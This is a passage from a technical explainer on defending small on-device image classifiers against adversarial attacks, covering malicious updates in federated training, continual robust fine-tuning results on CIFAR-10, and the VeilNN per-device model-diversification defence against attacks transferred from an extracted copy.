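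Qi and colleagues also consider devices that deliberately send harmful updates, which most work on federated adversarial training ignores. Plain averaging, as in FDA3, has no defence against them. If nine devices send a gradient of 0.1 for some weight and a captured tenth device sends −10, the average is −0.91, and the weight moves in the attacker's direction. Lorica therefore combines updates in a way meant to limit the influence of outliers. Participants can also use their own models to build adversarial examples that attack other participants' models. *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) relates this risk to how similar the participants' data are.

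### Adding a new family without losing the old protection

Continual robust training keeps the work on the manufacturer's server. Dai and colleagues start from a network trained against one attack and fine-tune it for ten passes each time a new one appears. They compare three ways to choose the attacks for this fine-tuning:

- use only the new attack;
- use all known attacks with the "max" method;
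- use one known attack per batch, favouring high recent losses as E-AT does. If the recent losses are 0.5 for L2 and 1.5 for warping, 75% of batches use warping.

They combine these with the penalty that keeps a picture's scores steady under attack. Their CIFAR-10 network, a WideResNet-28-10, was first trained against L2 changes of 0.5 and was then exposed to the warping attack. Warping is a new attack family for this network, unlike SIMBA in the FDA3 tests. The table also shows accuracy under L∞ changes, which were not yet part of training. "Both" is union accuracy over L2 and warping.

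| Fine-tuning | Clean | L2 | Warping | Both | L∞, 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 69.7% | 2.1% | – | 28.4% | – |
| New attack only | 80.9% | 45.5% | 54.5% | 41.1% | 6.1% | 2.8 |
| "max" | 83.7% | 57.1% | 58.7% | 51.3% | 12.5% | 4.0 |
| One attack per batch | 84.7% | 57.9% | 54.3% | 48.1% | 14.4% | 2.4 |
| New attack only, with penalty | 87.2% | 62.2% | 61.5% | 55.0% | 21.4% | 4.2 |
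| One attack per batch, with penalty | 86.0% | 59.2% | 65.1% | 55.8% | 15.4% | 3.5 |

Fine-tuning on warping alone lowered the network's accuracy under L2 attacks by 24 points. Continuing to train on L2 attacks halved that drop, and the penalty reduced it further. However, the networks in the last two rows had been trained with the penalty from the beginning. They already had 48.2% accuracy under warping before any fine-tuning, so much of their advantage came from the original training, which took 17.2 hours instead of 8.7.

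In the L∞ column, every updated version lost much of the protection against L∞ changes that it had gained by chance from L2 training. With the penalty, accuracy fell from 34.0% to between 15% and 21%. A manufacturer that tests an update only against the attacks it has trained on would miss this loss.

Dai and colleagues then added L∞ and recolouring attacks in two more rounds. The network that trained only on the newest attack ended with 3.9% accuracy under warping and a union accuracy of 2.5% over the four attacks. Training on one attack per batch with the penalty gave a union accuracy of 34.9%, and "max" without the penalty gave 36.0%. Both took about 27 hours in total, but the last update took 3.4 hours with the penalty and 8.5 hours with "max", which has to run every known attack. The penalty therefore moves work from the updates to the original training, which happens before the new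 attacks appear. Clean accuracy was also four points higher with the penalty.

Training a new network from scratch on all four attacks with "max" gave a slightly better union accuracy of 37.4%, but it took 61 hours and would have to start again for a fifth attack.

The penalty helped less on ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet categories, and generally didn't help on CIFAR-100. On both datasets, training from scratch beat fine-tuning. Dai and colleagues suggest that a network may need extra weights as the list of attacks grows, which is difficult on a microcontroller. The CIFAR-10 network they used is already far too large for such a chip, so it is still unknown how many attack families a microcontroller model can learn to resist before it starts losing robustness to the earlier ones.

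### One captured device exposes the others

An attacker without access to a microcontroller model's weights has to train a substitute network or make thousands of queries to fool it. Neither is necessary if the attacker can extract the model from one device and the other devices run exact copies. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) study this situation for phone apps and other edge devices in *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others*. The attacker unpacks the app, reads the weights and uses them to run an attack such as PGD. Because the networks are identical, any picture that fools the extracted copy also fools the others.

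In one comparison, adversarial training stopped 0% of the attacks carried over from a captured device. Adversarial training can make pictures that fool the captured copy rarer, but it can't stop the attacker from reusing them. If the test counts only those pictures, the result must be 0% for any defence that leaves the copies identical, however few the attacker finds. Adding random noise inside the network hardly helped either, stopping at most 5.2% of attacks, and 0.8% when the attacker could try ten times.

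Their own defence, VeilNN, gives each user a different version of the model. It makes two kinds of change.

- It adds, splits and merges layers in ways designed to leave the network's answers the same. This makes it harder to reconstruct the original from a captured copy.
- It slightly changes the weights. It writes a layer's weights as W = UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds a list of strengths (the singular values), and adds different random amounts to Σ in each copy.

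Only the weight changes can stop an adversarial image made for one copy from fooling another, because networks that compute the same outputs have the same adversarial examples. Zhang and colleagues argue that the success rate of a transferred attack is at most κ · cos θ, where κ depends on the task and θ is the angle between the most harmful directions for the two copies. But their derivation assumes small changes. If no singular value changes by more than 10%, cos θ is at least 0.98 by their formula, which leaves the attacker almost as well off as before. The protection they measured must therefore come from larger changes or from something the derivation leaves out.

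At the recommended strengths, VeilNN stopped 49.2% of transferred attacks on average, ranging from 43.7% for PGD to 57.7% for FGSM. The altered models were on average 3.3% less accurate on ordinary pictures. Retraining a separate model for each device stopped 44.3% of attacks at the lowest attack strength and 29.8% at the highest, compared with 56.9% and 35.3% for VeilNN.

The manufacturer also has to keep the original model secret. Attacks built on the original succeeded 80.0% of the time against the altered copies, compared with 45.5% for attacks built on another copy.

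Zhang and colleagues did not combine VeilNN with adversarial training, although the two address different parts of the problem. A company could not simply add VeilNN to FDA3, because FDA3's server averages gradients weight by weight, which requires every device to have the same network, while VeilNN gives each device a different one. The company could instead fine-tune the original network on its own server and generate a new altered copy for each device, but it would then have to quantise and test each copy separately for every update.
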